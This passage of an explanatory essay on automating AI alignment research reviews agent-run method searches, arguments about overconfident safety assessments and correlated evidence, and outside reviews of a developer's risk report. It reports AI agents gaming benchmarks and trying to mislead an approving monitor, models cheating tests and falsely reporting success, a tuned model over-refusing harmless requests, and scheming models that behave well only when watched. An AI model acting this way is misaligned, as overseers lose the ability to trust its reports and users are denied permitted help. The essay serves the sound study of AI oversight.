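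Some of the winners' lead may have been luck. The team ran the Petri audit, in which lower scores are safer, on methods from different places in the deception ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method did slightly better than the mid-ranked one, 2.1 against 2.5. Two kinds of failure are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that most of the real benefit came from finding a reasonable method rather than the top-ranked one.

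The retrained models may also have lost some ability. The system rejected a method only if a model clearly got worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the system could miss a drop of around 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

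### The survey's value and accuracy

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed some of them and repeated the work on sycophancy. These are the best scores after 150 methods:

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No access to one another's results | 17.1% |
| The survey but no internet | 29.4% |
| Neither the survey nor the internet | 20.7% |

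The experiment does not show whether reading the survey helped, because each row in the table is a single run, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than the gaps in the table. Without the internet, agents with the survey scored 8.7 points higher than agents without it. Agents with everything, including internet access, scored 6.1 points lower than those with the survey and no internet. Web access could have distracted them, but the difference is more likely to be chance.

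They describe no check that the survey's entries match the cited papers. The monitors compare each agent's paper with its code, not with its references. By contrast, a second expert reviewed each human idea, partly to see whether the cited work supported it.

One reference suggests that some errors were missed. The best human idea and the best agent method for deception cite the same earlier paper, with the same identification number but different titles and years. The number shows that the paper first appeared in March 2024, which fits the human citation, while the agent's citation gives 2025.

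Such a mistake does little harm in this system. If an entry wrongly lists a method as effective, an agent wastes half an hour trying it and gets a poor score. An entry that wrongly lists a method as ineffective is worse, because the agents may never try it and so never discover the error. Mistakes would also matter more if someone used the survey as evidence that a model is safe, since no benchmark would test that conclusion.

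Reading the same literature may also have made the agents' ideas more alike. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In another experiment, the researchers gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from. Their methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

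This concentration did not obviously lower the scores, and agents working on two failures switched to a different kind of training halfway through because it worked better. But it does make the 150 attempts far from independent.

### Errors that nobody notices

Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose problems that a benchmark can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider the rest of alignment research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They argue that automation could lead developers to release a dangerous model that they believe is safe, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research.

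The argument starts from a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers assess the next. Before releasing a model, developers produce an overall safety assessment, which here means an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

Researchers can't give a model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about what the model would do with a real opportunity. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at some of these judgements and therefore can't reliably correct an agent's mistakes.

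Training could make the remaining errors harder to find. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose that of 100 research reports, 20 have an obvious error and 10 have a subtle one that reviewers always miss. If training removes all the obvious errors, the reports are better, with only 10 errors left. But reviewers go from catching two-thirds of the errors to catching none, and they may conclude that the research is sound.

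Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents could also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists long believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment research, an overconfident assessment could lead to disaster before anyone finds the error.

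The paper cites some evidence that current models produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. But researchers caught these errors, so they are weak evidence about errors that nobody can catch. The paper's case is theoretical, and it does not estimate how many mistakes would escape review.

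Having a second AI system check the first works only if the two make different mistakes, and in the screening tests language models mostly agreed with one another. An AI reviewer is also more useful when it points out a missing study, which a person can look up, than when it reports that nothing is missing, which a person can't quickly confirm.

### Why twenty findings may count as three

An overall safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI models behave, the evidence from all of them fails.

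A standard statistical formula shows how much this can matter. If n findings are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation r between their errors, together they carry as much weight as this many independent findings:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 20 findings and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more findings of the same kind hardly helps:

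| Number of findings | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The effective number of findings can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, so a correlation of 0.3 limits it to 3.3. Five independent findings would therefore provide more information than a thousand findings with that correlation. When the correlation is 1, every finding repeats the same information, as when a program counts a preprint and its journal version as two studies.

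Ignoring correlation between findings can greatly distort a safety assessment. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each finding on its own doubles the odds that it is safe. Twenty independent findings would raise the odds to 2²⁰, or about a million to one. If the findings are correlated and provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the odds are 2³, or eight to one, which leaves an 11% chance that the model is unsafe. An assessor who ignored the correlation would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100,000.

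The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real correlation between alignment findings. Using one number for every pair also simplifies the real pattern. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on a shared assumption even if no two of them look related, and that correlations can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every finding that depended on this being impossible would become unreliable at once.

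AI agents are likely to raise the correlation. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents running on the same model also share its training data and blind spots. Developers could reduce the problem by using models from several companies, relying on very different kinds of experiment, and having some people work without seeing the agents' results.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest other remedies. Assessors could map which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, as engineers already do in safety cases. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but the assessors would have to trust its choice. More ambitiously, an agent could run a small number of new experiments that capture what a large literature has found, leaving people with much less to check. A second agent would see only these experiments and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy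 of its predictions would measure how well the experiments represent the literature, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

### The case for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can check a lot of alignment research the way they check other science. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they look at whether a number went up, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents did. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can do little except think and argue.

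Many alignment studies are normal science in this sense. Some have tested whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in other ways, and others have tested whether auditors can discover a model's hidden objective. People have a good record of judging such work in biology and physics. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can examine and change every part of a model and repeat the experiment at computer speed. Companies also want AI that can do reliable research in medicine and engineering, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same checking problems.

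He also expects checkable research to help with research that is harder to check. Researchers could withhold recent string theory results from an AI model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the right answers. If a method for supervising AI works in this test, they have some reason to trust it on questions where nobody knows the answer. This reasoning depends on the model behaving similarly on both kinds of question. It would fail if the model were scheming and behaved well only when people could check its work.

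Even when a model is not scheming, an experiment can give the same result every time and still not measure what researchers think it measures. A model may score well on an honesty test because it has learned to be honest or because it has learned what honesty tests look like, and researchers will not learn which by repeating the test.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. He accepts that a mistaken safety assessment could do much more harm than a mistake in ordinary AI development, where a company can try again. He also says that an assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. They differ mainly on how much difficult conceptual work remains. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the kinds of experiments researchers already do can produce an AI system that safely matches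 top human experts at alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to train agents to make the judgements that matter most.

### Weighing the evidence about real models

Developers already have to combine such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long assessment of whether its models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. The assessment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that known misalignment would cause little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

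Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the current models' training, and tests of those models. These arguments are probably correlated. The report lists one limitation as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, and behave better as a result, both the current tests and the record of earlier models would look more reassuring than they should. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but a Claude model is likely to share some blind spots with the models under assessment.

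METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

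Good reviewers often accept a conclusion without accepting all the reasons for it. The difference matters here because each more capable model weakens an argument from limited ability, but might not weaken one from good alignment. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's comments did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

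METR had more access for its next assessment, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

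Outside review can still lead to corrections. After reviewing Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, METR published an updated review in which it expected changes to the report's public version (METR, 2026).

### Shared sources and unsound findings

The five automated researchers all read one survey and could miss the same methods, just as the tools built on CORD-19 missed many of the same papers. The five are also copies of one model, a problem the pandemic tools mostly did not have, because in 2020 different teams wrote the software and different people read the results. A second survey by the same agents would probably have many of the same gaps as the first.

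Paywalls kept many medical papers out of CORD-19, while most published alignment research is free to read. In alignment, the missing evidence is more often inside companies, as METR's redactions show, so a better search tool cannot find it.

Unsound findings can enter an alignment review as easily as the fabricated ivermectin trial entered several meta-analyses. They may be harder to remove, because forum posts have no formal retraction system. If an author edits or deletes a post after an agent has surveyed it, the survey will still contain the original claim.

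Alignment researchers can often repeat an experiment much faster than medical researchers can. Someone with a suitable graphics processor can retrain a small model in half an hour, while rerunning a trial of 600 patients would take far longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have published their code and benchmarks, so others can test their claims. However, outsiders cannot repeat an experiment that used a company's unreleased model, and being able to repeat an experiment helps only if someone does it.

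The agents can also produce unsound findings themselves. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 attempts Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one of these reached the top three. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result. But the monitor may have missed some cheating because it was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8.

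### Benchmarks and outcomes

Kaggle's organisers made their contest easier to judge by replacing open questions with tables, and benchmarks similarly make alignment methods easier to judge. With benchmarks, the agents can test an idea in half an hour, while the RECOVERY trial took nearly three months to recruit patients. Testing 150 methods would take 75 hours of training, or 15 hours if five agents shared the work. Faster reading could therefore save a larger share of the time in alignment research than in drug testing, at least for failures that researchers can already measure.

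A good score is useful only if it reflects the behaviour people care about. When the researchers scored agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second, and it made the model 12% worse on a third. In a larger experiment on ten failures at once, the version with the highest safety score, 48, got it partly by refusing more harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this and added a check that rejected that version, and the best version to pass scored 22.

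The extra tests caught both problems because someone had anticipated them. No benchmark exists for an alignment failure that nobody has imagined, just as facts that had no column were left out of Kaggle's tables. Chen, Wen and Kirchner list this among the main ways their approach could fail.

The RECOVERY trial also gave medicine an outside test of its conclusions, because its count of deaths did not depend on what any paper, reviewer or program had concluded about a drug. Alignment researchers have partial substitutes, including hidden benchmarks, automated audits and reviews by organisations such as METR. These can expose errors, but they are less independent than a count of deaths. In the Petri audits, for example, one Claude model both played the user and judged the conversations. None of these substitutes measures the most important outcome, which is how a very capable model behaves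 once it has a real opportunity to cause serious harm.

The most important difference between medicine and alignment research is that doctors could see how a drug affected the patients in a trial before deciding whether to give it to everyone else. A wrong guess could seriously harm those patients, but the harm was limited. If a developer releases a highly capable model that is scheming, the first clear evidence could be an irreversible catastrophe.

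Less capable models provide some real-world evidence. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents in 2026. Developers can learn from such failures while the damage is still small. But a model that behaved well until it was capable of serious harm would not provide these early warnings.
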